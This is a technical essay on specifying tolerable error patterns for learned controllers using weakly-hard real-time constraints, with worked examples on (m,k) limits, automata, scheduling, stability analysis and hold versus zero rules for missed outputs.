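# Specifying tolerable error patterns for learned controllers in safety-critical systems

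## Error rates, error patterns and the control loop

In feedback control, a computer keeps a physical machine doing what its designers intended by repeatedly measuring it, calculating a correction and applying it, often many times a second. Cruise control, robot arms and automatic insulin pumps all work this way. In a growing number of these systems, a trained model does part of the work, and its outputs are sometimes wrong. One wrong output rarely does much harm, since a correct one usually follows a moment later, but a long enough run of wrong outputs can end in a crash. An error pattern is the order and spacing of the wrong outputs over time. Specifying a tolerable pattern means writing down, before the machine goes into service, which arrangements of errors it can withstand.

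### One pass through the loop

For historical reasons, control engineers call whatever is being controlled the plant. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) gives a pendulum, a chemical dilution process and the workload of a datacenter as examples.

One pass of the loop is a step: sense, estimate, act. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe a loop in which sensors read the plant, a neural network turns the readings into an estimate of its state (position, speed and so on), and a controller computes a command from that estimate. For a plant that behaves linearly, or nearly so around its normal working point, they write the result of one step as

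x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k]

where x[k] is the plant's state at step k and u[k] is the command. The matrix Φ describes how the plant would carry on by itself until the next step, and Γ how far a command can push it in that time. A simple controller multiplies the estimated state by a fixed matrix of gains, K, and adds a reference value: u[k] = −Kx̂[k] + x_r[k]. The hat marks an estimate, which may differ from the truth.

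A trained model can supply that estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) deals with a learned perception module that feeds a separate controller. In its driving example, the module could output the car's distance from the line it should follow, and the controller could brake hard whenever that distance passes a threshold. The model only estimates the distance, and the braking rule is one line that anybody can read. A trained model can also choose the action itself, going directly from camera image to steering angle. Here, "learned controller" refers to both arrangements, and "learned perception" to the one in which the model only estimates.

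The model's place in the control loop affects what its errors do. If the model supplies an estimate, an error reaches the plant through the controller, and the controller's gains determine how wrong the command is. If the controller brakes at a threshold, a fairly large error that leaves the estimate below the threshold changes nothing, while a tiny error that pushes it across triggers hard braking. If the model chooses the action itself, the error goes directly into the control input u[k].

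The definition of an error depends on the type of output. An engineer can check an estimated distance with a tape measure, but several different steering angles may be acceptable at a given moment. A specification therefore has to state the criterion for counting an output as an error.

### Errors and failures

A controller can produce a wrong output without causing an accident. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They define an error as the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, a fault as its cause, and a failure as a departure from correct service. They note that many errors never reach the system's outward behaviour. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.

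In a control loop, an error can be defined more narrowly as a step at which the component's output is wrong by the stated criterion. A failure is a breach of safety by the whole system, such as a car leaving its lane or a patient's glucose falling dangerously low. The specification exists to prevent failures, so errors matter only to the extent that they lead to failures.

A control loop can fail in this sense even if it passes control theory's classical test of stability, which is whether the plant returns to its operating point after a disturbance. Xu and colleagues point out that a stable system can still behave dangerously on the way back. For example, a car that swerves across the next lane and then settles in its own passes the stability test.

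How many errors it takes to cause a failure depends on the situation as well as the component. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) analyses a car that has to stop for a pedestrian based on a classifier's labels. The analysis fixes the classifier's precision (the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right) and its recall (the share of real pedestrians that it labels as such). The probability that the car stops where it should still falls as its initial speed rises, because a faster car has less room for the classifier's mistakes. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about late outputs, which may have very different consequences in steady running and in a critical manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections.

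Checks on learned components still tend to focus on errors. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) criticizes existing runtime monitors for tracking the component's mispredictions, when the system's safety violations are what matter.

### Ten errors in a hundred steps

Suppose a loop runs at 10 steps a second and its component makes 10 errors in 100 steps. If every tenth output is wrong, a correct output replaces each wrong one after a tenth of a second. If the ten errors are consecutive, the plant goes without a correct output for a full second. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 2 metres during an isolated error and 20 metres during the run of ten. The error rate is 10 percent in both cases, and any other statistic that only counts errors would also be the same for both.

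The usual scores for trained models are statistics of this kind. Average precision, a standard score for object detectors, does not reflect how errors are distributed across images. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) observes that, when detectors run on faulty hardware, one image with a large number of false detections can affect the score as much as many images with a few each.

Vreman and colleagues report that engineers who study timing also commonly treat faults as nearly independent events and limit how often they occur. But they cite studies in the car industry indicating that missed deadlines can come in bursts, and an industrial survey in which a significant share of systems suffered blackouts that could last more than ten consecutive periods of the control task.

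Camera errors are not independent. If they were, an average error rate would be nearly enough. At a rate of 10 percent, the chance that ten given steps in a row are all wrong would be one in ten billion, and a designer could ignore such a block. *Failing to Learn* (2017) suggests that a detector's errors could be traced to conditions such as tree-lined streets and driving into the sun, and a car that is driving into the sun at one step is still doing so at the next. In the car-following experiments of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the resulting gap in detection had a much stronger effect on collisions than the overall frequency of detection.

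### Why isolated errors do little harm

Much of the protection comes from the plant's inertia. Suppose a wrong command makes a car accelerate by 2 metres per second squared more than it should. After t seconds the car is ½ × 2 × t² metres ahead of where it should be. An error lasting a tenth of a second puts it 1 centimetre ahead, and one lasting a full second puts it 1 metre ahead, so ten times the duration gives a hundred times the displacement. The car is also going too fast, by 0.2 metres per second after the short error and 2 after the long one, and later steps have to correct that. If errors are evenly spaced, the loop has nine correct steps to do so before the next error. In the equation above, a short sampling period makes Γ small, so a single wrong u[k] can't shift the state very far.

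Kim and Shin (1994), in *On the Maximum Feedback Delay in a Linear/Nonlinear Control System*, express a plant's inertia as a figure that designers can use. They calculate the longest time the controlling computer can behave faultily without the plant losing stability or leaving its allowed states. They were considering electromagnetic interference, such as that from lightning, which can disrupt a computer without damaging its parts. Their analysis covers both a computer that stops updating its command and one that sends wrong commands.

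Magalhães and Silva (1999), in *Stabilizing Pre-Run-Time Schedules With the Help of Grace Time*, describe a related quantity, grace time, which is the interval between a control program's nominal deadline and a later one. After the nominal deadline the program's result is less useful than intended, and after the later one the delay becomes catastrophic. In the case studies they cite, grace time ranges from a few milliseconds for very critical control loops to tens of seconds for supervisory control, so a limit counted in steps is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. Ten steps last a tenth of a second on the pendulum test rig that Vreman and colleagues sampled every 10 milliseconds, but one second on the car above.

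Inertia gives less protection when the plant is unstable by itself, because without good commands the plant moves away from its operating point, and it speeds up the further it goes. Kim and Shin treat such plants as the usual case, and mention aircraft designers who go to the edge of instability to save fuel.

Software that runs after the component can also compensate for its errors. Camera-based self-driving systems commonly pair the detector with a tracker, a program that estimates each object's position in each new frame from its past motion. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker keeps the pedestrian on the car's map.

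The arithmetic is easy to follow with a cruder filter, in which the car acts on the majority of the detector's last five outputs. If a pedestrian is in view throughout, this filter removes errors that occur at every tenth step, because any five consecutive outputs contain at most one. It does not shorten a block of ten consecutive errors. The majority becomes wrong at the third error and stays wrong through the second step after the block ends, so the controller still receives ten wrong outputs in a row, 0.2 seconds later. The filter also delays correct detections, since it needs three frames to report a pedestrian who steps into view.

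This vote tolerates any two errors in five consecutive steps, but not always three. This limit specifies a tolerable error pattern in the same form that real-time engineers use for missed deadlines.

### Hard, soft and weakly-hard deadlines

In real-time systems, a late result has little or no value. A control program typically has a deadline at every step, and it misses the deadline if its output arrives too late to be used. A hard deadline must never be missed, while missing a soft one only lowers the quality of the service. A weakly-hard constraint lies between the two and allows a limited number of misses within any window of consecutive steps. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) illustrates such a constraint with four misses within 20 activations of a task in a vehicle. If the task breaks the constraint, the vehicle may reach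 its destination late or even hit something.

The idea comes from *Weakly hard real-time systems* (Bernat, Burns and Liamosi, 2001), which observed that most systems with hard deadlines could miss a few, provided that the misses happen in a known and predictable way. Soft deadlines usually give no such predictability. According to *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing these systems, the advantage of a weakly-hard constraint is that it can still support a firm guarantee of safety, whereas a soft deadline permits any miss.

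Tolerating some missed deadlines can improve control. A designer who insists on meeting every deadline has to leave time for the slowest possible run of the program, and Vreman and colleagues argue that this leads to low sampling rates and ultimately to worse performance than necessary. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) likewise holds that allowing some misses may sometimes improve a control system.

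Work on safety arguments for automated driving contains a similar idea. *The missing link* (2021) defines a "hazardous misperception pattern" as a kind of driving situation paired with a condition that picks out every sequence of misperceptions that would cause hazardous behaviour there, such as starting a turn when an oncoming car is too close. A specification of tolerable errors needs roughly the opposite condition, one that picks out the sequences that would not cause hazardous behaviour. The paper intentionally does not provide a formal language for writing the condition, but weakly-hard constraints offer a rather terse one.

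Researchers devised that language for deadline misses, though, which have two advantages over wrong outputs. Engineers can partly control the pattern of misses, because they choose the order in which a processor runs its tasks. Xu and colleagues construct schedules whose misses leave the plant within a safe distance of its intended course. Misses are also easy to detect, because the output is absent at the deadline. Detection matters in Kim and Shin's account of a computer fault, where the system holds the last command during recovery, but only once it has detected the fault. Until then, wrong commands can keep reaching the plant, and Kim and Shin think these may do more damage than missing updates would.

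Nobody schedules a neural network's errors, and its wrong outputs arrive on time and look much like its right ones, so it is an open question whether a limit on error patterns suits such a component. Using one requires finding out which patterns the plant can tolerate and showing that the network's errors will stay within them. The first task is easier, because the plant's tolerance for bad commands depends on physics and an engineer can try to calculate it. It is much less clear that anyone can do the second, especially when one error makes the next more likely.

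## Weakly-hard constraints: limits on missed deadlines within a window

Limits on missed deadlines within a window are older than the name "weakly hard". In 1995 Moncef Hamdaoui and Parameswaran Ramanathan introduced the (m, k)-firm deadline for streams of messages that queue for a single server. A stream satisfies this constraint if at least m of any k consecutive messages meet their deadlines. In 2001 Bernat and colleagues defined a family of four such constraints and worked out exactly when one is harder to satisfy than another.

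Here, an (m, k) limit allows at most m missed deadlines in any k consecutive steps. In the sequences below, H stands for a step whose output arrives by its deadline (a hit), and M stands for a step whose output does not (a miss).

The window slides one step at a time. For example, a (1, 3) limit allows one miss in any three consecutive steps. The sequence HHMMHH breaks this limit because the window HMM contains two misses. Checking only the separate blocks HHM and MHH would not reveal the violation, since each contains just one miss.

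Of the 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences of hits and misses over five steps, nine satisfy the (1, 3) limit. One has no misses, and five have a single miss. The other three have two misses, which must be separated by at least two hits: MHHMH, MHHHM and HMHHM. The remaining seven sequences with two misses break the limit, although their miss rate is also 40 percent. Every sequence with three or more misses breaks it too.

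The same method works for longer sequences. A valid sequence ends either in a hit, added to any valid sequence one step shorter, or in HHM, added to any valid sequence three steps shorter. The number of valid five-step sequences is therefore the 6 valid four-step sequences plus the 3 valid two-step sequences, or 9. For 20 steps, 2,745 of just over a million possible sequences are valid.

### Four kinds of limit

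The four constraints differ in whether they count hits or misses and whether these must be consecutive. The documentation of WeaklyHard.jl, a Julia toolbox for analysing them, uses the labels AnyHit, AnyMiss, RowHit and RowMiss.

| Type | Example | Keeps it | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyHit | at least 2 hits in any 3 steps | HHMHHM | HMHMHH |
| AnyMiss | at most 2 misses in any 5 steps | MMHHHM | MHMHMH |
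| RowHit | at least 2 consecutive hits in any 5 steps | MMHHMM | HMHMHM |
| RowMiss | at most 3 consecutive misses | MMMHMM | HMMMMH |

AnyHit and AnyMiss are interchangeable, because at least h hits in k steps means at most k − h misses. RowMiss can be written as an (m, k) limit. For example, if no run of misses is longer than three, any four consecutive steps include a hit, so the limit is (3, 4). *Weakly Hard Systems*, the manual of another Julia library, RealTimeScheduling, omits one of the types found in the literature because it is equivalent to "meet any".

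RowHit, by contrast, requires consecutive hits. In the table, MMHHMM keeps the RowHit limit with only two hits, while HMHMHM has three but breaks the limit because no two are consecutive. This limit suits a computation that needs several good inputs in succession. For example, a program that estimates speed by comparing two successive camera frames cannot produce an estimate if every second frame is missing.

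Readers need to check whether m in an (m, k) constraint counts deadline hits or misses, because papers differ. Hamdaoui and Ramanathan used it for hits, as do Xu and colleagues. *Efficient System Verification with Multiple Weakly-Hard Constraints for Runtime Monitoring* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses it for misses. So (2, 20) can mean that a system tolerates 18 misses in 20 steps, or only two. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026), a paper about defending control systems against attackers, gives both definitions, but its experiments treat (0, 1) as the hard deadline, which only makes sense if m counts misses.

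Limits on consecutive misses are also easy to misread, because papers define the same symbol differently. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, ⟨3⟩ allows three misses in a row and forbids a fourth. *From Iteration to System Failure* (Gujarati, Nasri and colleagues, 2019) uses ⟨3⟩ to forbid the third.

### A small machine that recognises the allowed sequences

A computer can check a sequence against a limit without storing the whole sequence. Xu and colleagues point out that the sequences allowed by a weakly-hard constraint form a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise them. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory is its current state.

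For example, a limit of at most three misses in a row can be represented by an automaton with four states, numbered 0 to 3 by the length of the current run of misses. It starts in state 0. A miss moves it up by one, and a hit returns it to 0 from any state. State 3 has no transition for a miss, so the automaton rejects any sequence with a fourth consecutive miss.

The automaton accepts the sequence MMHMMMH, passing through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0. On HMMMM, it passes through states 0, 1, 2 and 3, then gets stuck on the last M.

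*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) explains that the walks through the automaton are exactly the allowed sequences. The paper also adds a third symbol, R for recovery, which marks the step at which a late computation completes in systems that let it finish and skip the next one.

Automata for other limits can be much larger. The smallest one for an (m, k) limit has as many states as there are ways to choose m positions out of k. That is 3 states for (1, 3), 190 for (2, 20) and 184,756 for (10, 20). Gujarati and colleagues ran into this growth when they tracked every possible recent history, and their analysis exceeded its one-hour time limit for every window longer than 11 steps. They could handle long windows by storing only the positions of the misses, when the limit allowed few misses or few hits.

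They attached a probability to each move of the automaton to calculate how long a system would run before first breaking its limit if misses came by chance, for example through electromagnetic interference. In their example, a loop runs at 100 steps a second, must be on time in at least three of any four consecutive steps, and has a one in ten billion chance of being late at any given step. This gives an average of 0.000036 late steps an hour. The loop breaks its limit only when a second late step comes within three steps of the first, and they find that such violations are nine orders of magnitude rarer than late steps.

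Nearly all of that gain comes from their assumption that steps are late independently of one another. If one late step in ten were followed immediately by another, violations would be only about ten times rarer than late steps.

### When one limit implies another

One limit implies another if every sequence that keeps the first also keeps the second. Wu and colleagues prove four rules of this kind for (m, k) limits. Applied to the (1, 3) limit, they give:

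- (2, 3), because a window with at most one miss also has at most two.
- (1, 2), because a shorter window can't contain more misses.
- (2, 6), because six steps are two windows of three.
- (2, 4), because one extra step can add at most one miss.

A single formula covers every case. To fit as many misses as possible into k′ steps under an (m, k) limit, start each block of k steps with m misses and fill the rest with hits. The number of misses is then

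⌊k′/k⌋ × m + min(m, k′ mod k)

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and k′ mod k is the remainder after dividing k′ by k. The (m, k) limit implies (m′, k′) exactly when this number is at most m′. For (1, 3) and a window of five steps it is 1 + 1 = 2, so (1, 3) implies (2, 5).

When one limit implies another, the reverse is usually false. For example, (1, 3) implies (2, 6), but (2, 6) allows MMHHHH, whose two consecutive misses violate (1, 3). Multiplying m and k by the same number therefore loosens a limit, even though the ratio stays the same.

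Sometimes neither of two weakly-hard constraints implies the other. *Examples*, in the WeaklyHard.jl documentation, compares requiring at least one hit (H) in any three steps with requiring at least two consecutive hits in any six. Repeating HMM, where M is a miss, satisfies the first constraint but never produces two hits in a row. Repeating HHMMM satisfies the second but violates the first because it has three misses in a row.

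These relations reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an engineer can test whether a plant stays safe under one given limit, and wants to know which of the 210 limits with windows of up to 20 steps it survives. If the plant is unsafe under (3, 4), it is also unsafe under every limit that (3, 4) implies, such as (4, 4) and (6, 8), because those limits allow every sequence that (3, 4) allows. If it is safe under (3, 4), it is also safe under the stricter (3, 5). Wu and colleagues use these relations to skip tests, and need at most 40.

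Vreman, Pates and Maggio (2022), in *WeaklyHard.jl*, use further relations, based on hits, to make their toolbox fast enough for large windows. They report that earlier tools could handle only one constraint at a time, and only if it was stated in terms of misses. Their toolbox accepts sets of constraints of all four types.

An engineer can also replace a complicated constraint with a looser one that is easier to analyse. A plant that is safe under the looser constraint is also safe under the original, but a plant that is unsafe under the looser constraint may still be safe under the original. *Over-approximation of weakly-hard constraints for control systems verification (Extended)* (de Maeyer, Hermanns and Maggio, 2026) applies this technique, called over-approximation, to weakly-hard constraints.

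### What a window limit guarantees about the average

An (m, k) limit caps the long-run miss rate at m/k, because a long sequence can be divided into blocks of k steps with at most m misses each. An incomplete block at the end adds at most m more misses, and its effect on the rate shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. A short stretch can exceed the cap. For example, MHHMH satisfies the (1, 3) limit but has two misses in five steps.

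A cap on the long-run miss rate does not guarantee a limit on misses within a window. Suppose a system has one miss followed by nine hits, then two misses followed by 18 hits, then three followed by 27, and so on. Its long-run miss rate is 10 percent, but its runs of misses keep getting longer, so for any window length, some window will eventually contain only misses.

A finite automaton can't enforce a cap on the running average either. The longer a system goes without a miss, the more misses it can have later without exceeding the cap. This allowance can grow without bound, so a fixed number of states can't keep track of it.

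Gujarati and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. The pendulum is 20 centimetres long, has a mass of half a kilogram, and gets a new command every 10 milliseconds. An earlier analysis found that it is stable in the long run if at least 76.51 percent of steps succeed. But we cannot tell from this figure what would happen if the first 50 steps failed and the pendulum went half a second without feedback.

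They replace the percentage with two limits, which are (234, 1000) and (4, 5) when converted to misses. The pendulum needs both. The first allows at most 234 misses in 1,000 steps, which keeps the success rate at 76.6 percent or more, but alone it would allow all 234 to be consecutive, leaving the pendulum without a new command for 2.34 seconds. The second prevents runs of more than four misses but would allow an 80 percent miss rate without the first.

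### How a scheduler keeps within the limit

The scheduler, the software that decides which task runs next, can usually enforce the limit on missed deadlines. It tracks which deadlines each task has recently met and can prioritise a task that is close to its limit.

In distance-based priority, Hamdaoui and Ramanathan's 1995 rule, the scheduler records each stream's last k outcomes and calculates how many consecutive misses from now would break that stream's limit. It then serves the stream with the smallest number.

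Suppose tasks A and B share a processor that can run only one of them at each step. A has a (1, 3) limit and B has a (2, 3) limit. Both start with no missed deadlines, and ties go to A.

| Step | A's distance | B's distance | Task that runs | A's outcome | B's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | A | H | M |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A | H | M |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | B | M | H |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | A | H | M |
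| 5 | 1 | 2 | A | H | M |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | B | M | H |

The pattern then repeats. One of the two tasks misses its deadline at every step, but both stay within their limits indefinitely. They could not share this processor if their deadlines were hard.

The rule does not guarantee in general that every stream stays within its limit. *Equivalent Matrix DBP for Streams with (m,k)* criticizes it for using only each stream's own distance from failure and ignoring message service times, deadlines and the other streams' requirements. Two streams can both reach a distance of one when there is time to serve only one of them, so the other exceeds its limit on missed deadlines.

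Bernat and Cayssials (2001), in *Guaranteed on-line weakly-hard real-time systems*, guarantee that weakly-hard constraints are met by giving the scheduler two modes. In normal mode, it can use any scheduling method, including one with no guarantees. When a constraint is at risk of being violated, the scheduler switches to a "panic mode", and engineers can check in advance whether this mode can meet the constraints.

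Another approach is to compute the whole schedule beforehand. In *Safety-Aware Flexible Schedule Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems using Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Xu, Ghosh and colleagues consider five controllers, including those for a car's suspension and cruise control, on a computer that can run only two in each 20-millisecond slot. They build an automaton for each controller from the limits under which its plant stays safe, then combine the five into one that accepts only schedules safe for all of them. As presented, the method requires all five controllers to run at the same period, which they acknowledge is restrictive.

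Some misses are outside any scheduler's control. Wu and colleagues give the example of a car that relies on radio messages from other vehicles. Network faults or attackers may block these messages, but the car can count the missing ones and slow down or stop if they exceed the limit. The car can therefore still use the limit to detect when its safety guarantee has lapsed, but nothing ensures that such lapses will be rare.

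### Spending permitted misses on security

If a plant can tolerate some misses, engineers can allow them deliberately. For instance, Wu and colleagues suggest saving computing time by accepting some messages without authentication, as long as these stay within the limit.

REPOSE, a system Banerjee and Hasan propose, uses permitted deadline misses to make time for recovery from attacks. It relies on a separate detector to flag a task that behaves abnormally, for example by running longer than expected. REPOSE can then clear the memory the task was using, discard its result and run it again, or do both. These steps take processor time and may make that task or others late.

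Before starting a recovery operation, REPOSE checks every task that the delay could affect. It goes ahead if each task would either still finish on time or has missed at most m − 1 deadlines over the last k steps, so that one more miss is tolerable. If no recovery operation passes the check, REPOSE raises an alarm and leaves the decision to an administrator.

Banerjee and Hasan tested the method on 5,000 computer-generated sets of ten tasks. With the tasks demanding 80 percent of the processor's time, they report an overhead of 0.06 percent, compared with 29 percent when the tasks could not miss any deadlines. The overhead roughly measures how often the security work would not fit. However, they generated the record of past misses at random, with a miss rate of about 5 percent in the main comparison. A task that has just had a burst of misses has no allowed misses left, so the method would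 do worse if attacks tended to coincide with overloads.

They also simulate an attack on two masses joined by a spring and a damper. The attacker corrupts the controller's input at two seconds, and the detector triggers REPOSE a second later. Clearing the memory alone is not enough, because the controller has already calculated a wrong state from the corrupted input. When REPOSE also discards that state and restarts the task, the masses return to their intended course.

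In effect, REPOSE turns a suspected wrong output into a missed deadline, and how well the plant tolerates missed deadlines is known. The same substitution could be useful for a learned controller, but only with a reliable detector of wrong outputs, which Banerjee and Hasan simply assume.

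## Working out which patterns a machine can survive

A scheduler can hold a control task to a limit such as at most three misses in any five steps, but someone first has to show that the plant is safe under that limit. This requires a model of the plant, a rule for what the actuator receives when an output is missing, and a boundary the plant must not cross. The calculation has to cover every sequence of hits and misses that the limit allows.

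### A plant described by one number

Suppose that one number x describes the plant, for example a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and that

x[k+1] = 1.5x[k] + u[k]

Without control, this plant's deviation from its operating point, x[k], grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The controller's command is u[k] = −x[k], so a hit halves the deviation. After a miss, the actuator receives no command, so u[k] = 0 and the deviation grows as it would without control. The deviation starts at 1 and must not exceed 4. Nothing else disturbs the plant.

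Stability only requires the deviation to die away eventually. If a fraction p of the steps are misses, the deviation changes by an average factor of 1.5^p × 0.5^(1−p) per step. This is below 1 when p is below about 0.63, so the plant is stable if fewer than about 63 percent of steps are misses in the long run. But four misses in a row raise the deviation from 1 to 1.5⁴ = 5.06, which exceeds the limit of 4, however rare misses are overall.

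Three misses in a row raise the deviation to 3.375, which is safe. But limiting runs to three misses is not enough to keep the plant safe, because one hit after three misses only lowers the deviation to 1.69, and three more misses then raise it to 5.70. After such a run, the plant needs two hits to bring the deviation below its starting value, to 3.375 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.84.

This suggests a (3, 5) limit, which provably bounds the deviation. Any permitted sequence splits into blocks of five steps with at most three misses each. Each block multiplies the deviation by at most 0.84, so every block starts at 1 or less. Within a block the deviation can grow by a factor of at most 3.375, so it never exceeds 3.375, however long the system runs.

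| Limit | Worst repeating pattern | Factor per repetition | Highest deviation | Stable? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | MH | 0.75 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| (2, 3) | MMH | 1.125 | passes 4 at step 17 | no | no |
| (3, 5) | MMMHH | 0.84 | 3.375 | yes | yes |
| (4, 7) | MMMMHHH | 0.63 | 5.06 | yes | no |

Of the three limits, only (3, 5) keeps the plant safe. The (2, 3) limit forbids the runs of three misses that (3, 5) allows, but it leaves too little time for recovery. The (4, 7) limit caps the long-run miss rate at 57 percent, below the 60 percent of (3, 5), and the deviation always dies away, but only after crossing the boundary.

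The inverted pendulum of Gujarati and colleagues likewise stays stable when 76.51 percent of steps succeed, but that figure does not establish what 50 skipped steps in a row would do. A rough calculation suggests that the pendulum might not survive them. If the pendulum is a weight at the end of a 20-centimetre rod and no control force acts on it, a small tilt grows by a factor of cosh(t√(g/ℓ)) in t seconds, where g is gravitational acceleration and ℓ is the rod's length. Fifty steps last half a second, so a tilt of one degree grows to about 17 degrees. Over four steps, the longest run allowed by the short-window limit they added, the tilt grows by only about 4 percent.

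### From two numbers to two matrices

Most plants need several numbers to describe them, such as position, speed and angle. The factors 0.5 and 1.5 then become matrices. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, combine the plant's state and the command now in force into a single list of numbers. Their controller calculates a command during one step and applies it at the start of the next. With the symbols from the first section and a reference value of zero, the plant always follows

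x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k]

and only the next command depends on whether the controller was on time:

- after a hit, u[k+1] = −Kx[k]
- after a miss with the zero rule, u[k+1] = 0
- after a miss with the hold rule, u[k+1] = u[k]

A hit multiplies the combined list by a fixed matrix A_H, and a miss multiplies it by another fixed matrix, A_M. Two misses followed by a hit multiply the list by A_H A_M A_M, where the rightmost matrix acts first. The loop is therefore a system that switches between two matrices, and the limit on misses restricts the order of switching.

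A single matrix is stable if its spectral radius, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1, because every deviation then dies away. With two matrices, testing each one separately is not enough. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) and the matrix with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5) both have a spectral radius of 0.5, so either is stable alone, but alternating them multiplies some deviations by about 4.5 every two steps. The order of multiplication matters here, unlike in the example with one number, where only the count of hits and misses affected the result.

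The joint spectral radius extends the test to a set of matrices. It is the limit, as μ grows, of the μ-th root of the largest spectral radius among all products of μ matrices from the set. This limit is the fastest average growth per matrix that any ordering can sustain, and the switching system is stable under every ordering exactly when it is below 1.

Maggio and colleagues apply this to a limit of n misses in a row by breaking every permitted sequence into runs that end in a hit. Their set contains A_H, A_H A_M, A_H A_M² and so on up to A_H A_Mⁿ, and these can occur in any order. In the example with one number, the set for n = 2 contains 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125. The joint spectral radius of a set of positive numbers is the largest of them, here 1.125, so the plant fails the test for n = 2. For n = 1 the largest is 0.75, so the plant passes.

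No algorithm can decide in every case whether a joint spectral radius is below 1, so software calculates an upper and a lower bound. An upper bound below 1 proves stability, and a lower bound above 1 proves that some permitted sequence destabilises the plant. If 1 lies between the bounds, they don't settle whether the plant is stable, though Maggio and colleagues say that modern methods usually bring the bounds very close together.

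The choice to limit consecutive deadline misses came from observations in industry. Manufacturers often aim to use more than 80 percent of a processor's time to save money, and they plan for average running times plus a margin. Misses then tend to come during short overloads, when a large share of jobs finish late.

A plant that is stable with up to n misses in a row is also stable under every (m, k) limit with m no larger than n. The reverse doesn't hold. A (3, 5) limit allows three misses in a row, and the plant with one number is stable under it, but that plant fails the test for three misses in a row, with a value of 1.69. Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues call such an analysis pessimistic for more general patterns, and offer a broader one in *Stability of linear systems under extended weakly hard constraint* (2022). The automata from the previous section make this possible. If every move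 of the automaton has its own matrix, the analysis can include only products that follow a path through the automaton, which excludes the impossible orderings.

### Bursts and the time to recover

Recovery time decided the outcome in the example, but none of the four standard limits can express a rule such as "up to three misses in a row, then at least two hits in a row". Vreman and colleagues add a fifth type that can, which allows a burst of up to m consecutive misses if a minimum number of consecutive hits follows.

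The simpler of the two stability tests assumes that the same burst and recovery repeat forever, so one matrix describes the whole cycle and its spectral radius is enough to determine stability. The stricter test lets the burst length vary from one cycle to the next, up to m, and uses the joint spectral radius.

The two tests can disagree considerably. Vreman and colleagues applied both to a Furuta pendulum, which a motor keeps upright by swinging the horizontal arm that carries it. Under the simpler test with the hold rule, the pendulum seemed to survive longer bursts when recoveries lasted exactly 1, 5, 9, 13 or 19 hits than when they were slightly shorter or longer. They attribute these peaks to the cycle length matching the system's natural frequencies. Such a match disappears as soon as one burst is a step longer than the last, so a designer should not rely on it.

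They also measure how much a burst degrades the performance of a plant that remains stable. Their cost function is a weighted sum of the squared deviation and the squared command, averaged over random disturbances. They calculate how high this cost rises relative to normal running, and how many hits the loop needs before it stays close to its normal level. A plant can pass the stability test and still do badly on both. Maggio and colleagues warn that even if a plant is stable with several misses in a row, running the controller that much less often would give dramatically worse performance than running a faster controller that occasionally misses.

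### Hold or zero

The rule for a missing output can completely change which patterns a machine can survive. In the earlier example of the plant with one number, starting at a deviation of 1, a hit produces the command −1 and brings the deviation to 0.5, after which the misses begin.

| Misses in a row | Deviation with zero | Deviation with hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −1.38 |
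| 3 | 1.69 | −3.06 |
| 4 | 2.53 | −5.59 |

Hold is better for one miss, because the plant still needs some correction. After that, the old command keeps pushing the plant even though it has already crossed its operating point, and the fourth miss takes it past the boundary.

A steady disturbance reverses the result. Suppose wind adds 1 to the deviation at every step, and the controller has settled on a command of −1 that cancels it. With hold, the deviation stays at 0 while the wind is steady. With zero, it grows to 1, 2.5 and then 4.75, which breaches the limit at the third miss.

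These two cases match the usual advice. Maggio and colleagues associate hold with controllers that work against a disturbance, such as one that keeps a helicopter at a constant height in wind. They associate zero with controllers that follow a set path, where the command is usually zero when the machine is where it should be. Vreman and colleagues add that zero may be safer for plants that are unstable by themselves.

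Experiments have not shown either hold or zero to be better overall. On the Furuta pendulum, neither rule was consistently better for stability. In their tutorial on imperfect components, Xu and colleagues calculated bounds on how far four systems could stray, among them an aircraft's pitch control and a model racing car, and hold gave the smaller bound in most cases. Vreman and colleagues also simulated 133 plants from a benchmark of industrial processes. They concluded that the choice between hold and zero affected performance significantly more than whether a late computation was aborted or allowed to finish. However, the benchmark contains only stable plants, so these results are weak evidence about unstable machines such as the pendulum.

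How the system handles a late computation still has some effect. The Furuta pendulum survived a consistently larger range of bursts when the system aborted the late computation and started a new one than when it let the late one finish, because a computation that finishes late uses old measurements. In the tutorial, letting it finish also never gave the smallest deviation. But Maggio and colleagues doubt that aborting is practical in many industrial systems, because the software may already have changed some internal values and would have to undo those changes cleanly.

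### How far the plant strays

Proving stability doesn't show how large the deviation can get, so a safety limit needs a separate calculation. In both the tutorial and their earlier scheduling paper, Xu and colleagues start from the nominal trajectory, the path the plant would follow with no misses. For any other sequence of hits and misses, they find the largest distance between the actual and nominal states at any step. The plant is safe under a limit on misses if this deviation stays within a chosen bound for every sequence the limit permits.

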